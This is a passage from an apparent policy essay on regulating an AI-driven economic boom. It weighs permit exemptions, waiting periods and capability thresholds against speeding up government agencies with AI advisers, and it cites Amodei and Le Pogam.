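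Limits also give power to whoever grants exemptions. A hospital will need electricity sooner than the permit system allows, and somebody has to decide whether a chip factory does too. If output doubles every year, a firm that is exempted from a three-month wait ends up 19 percent larger than an equal rival that isn't, and if output doubles every three months, it ends up twice as large. Officials could then decide which firms survived, and firms would have a strong reason to bribe or lobby them.

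Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules to suit themselves. A uniform waiting period leaves officials less discretion than case-by-case permits do. Amodei's capability thresholds would leave them a great deal of discretion, because the agency would decide where to set the thresholds.

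The remaining alternative is to speed up institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. In the earlier example, AI advisers let an agency keep up with an economy that doubled every year instead of every two and a half years. If the government left the agency alone and held the economy to the slower pace, the economy would be four times its original size after five years, rather than 32 times.

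A faster agency is clearly better if it works, but legislators would have to change its procedures before the boom began. Governments already issue permits for power stations, so they could slow the permits down while they worked on the other changes.
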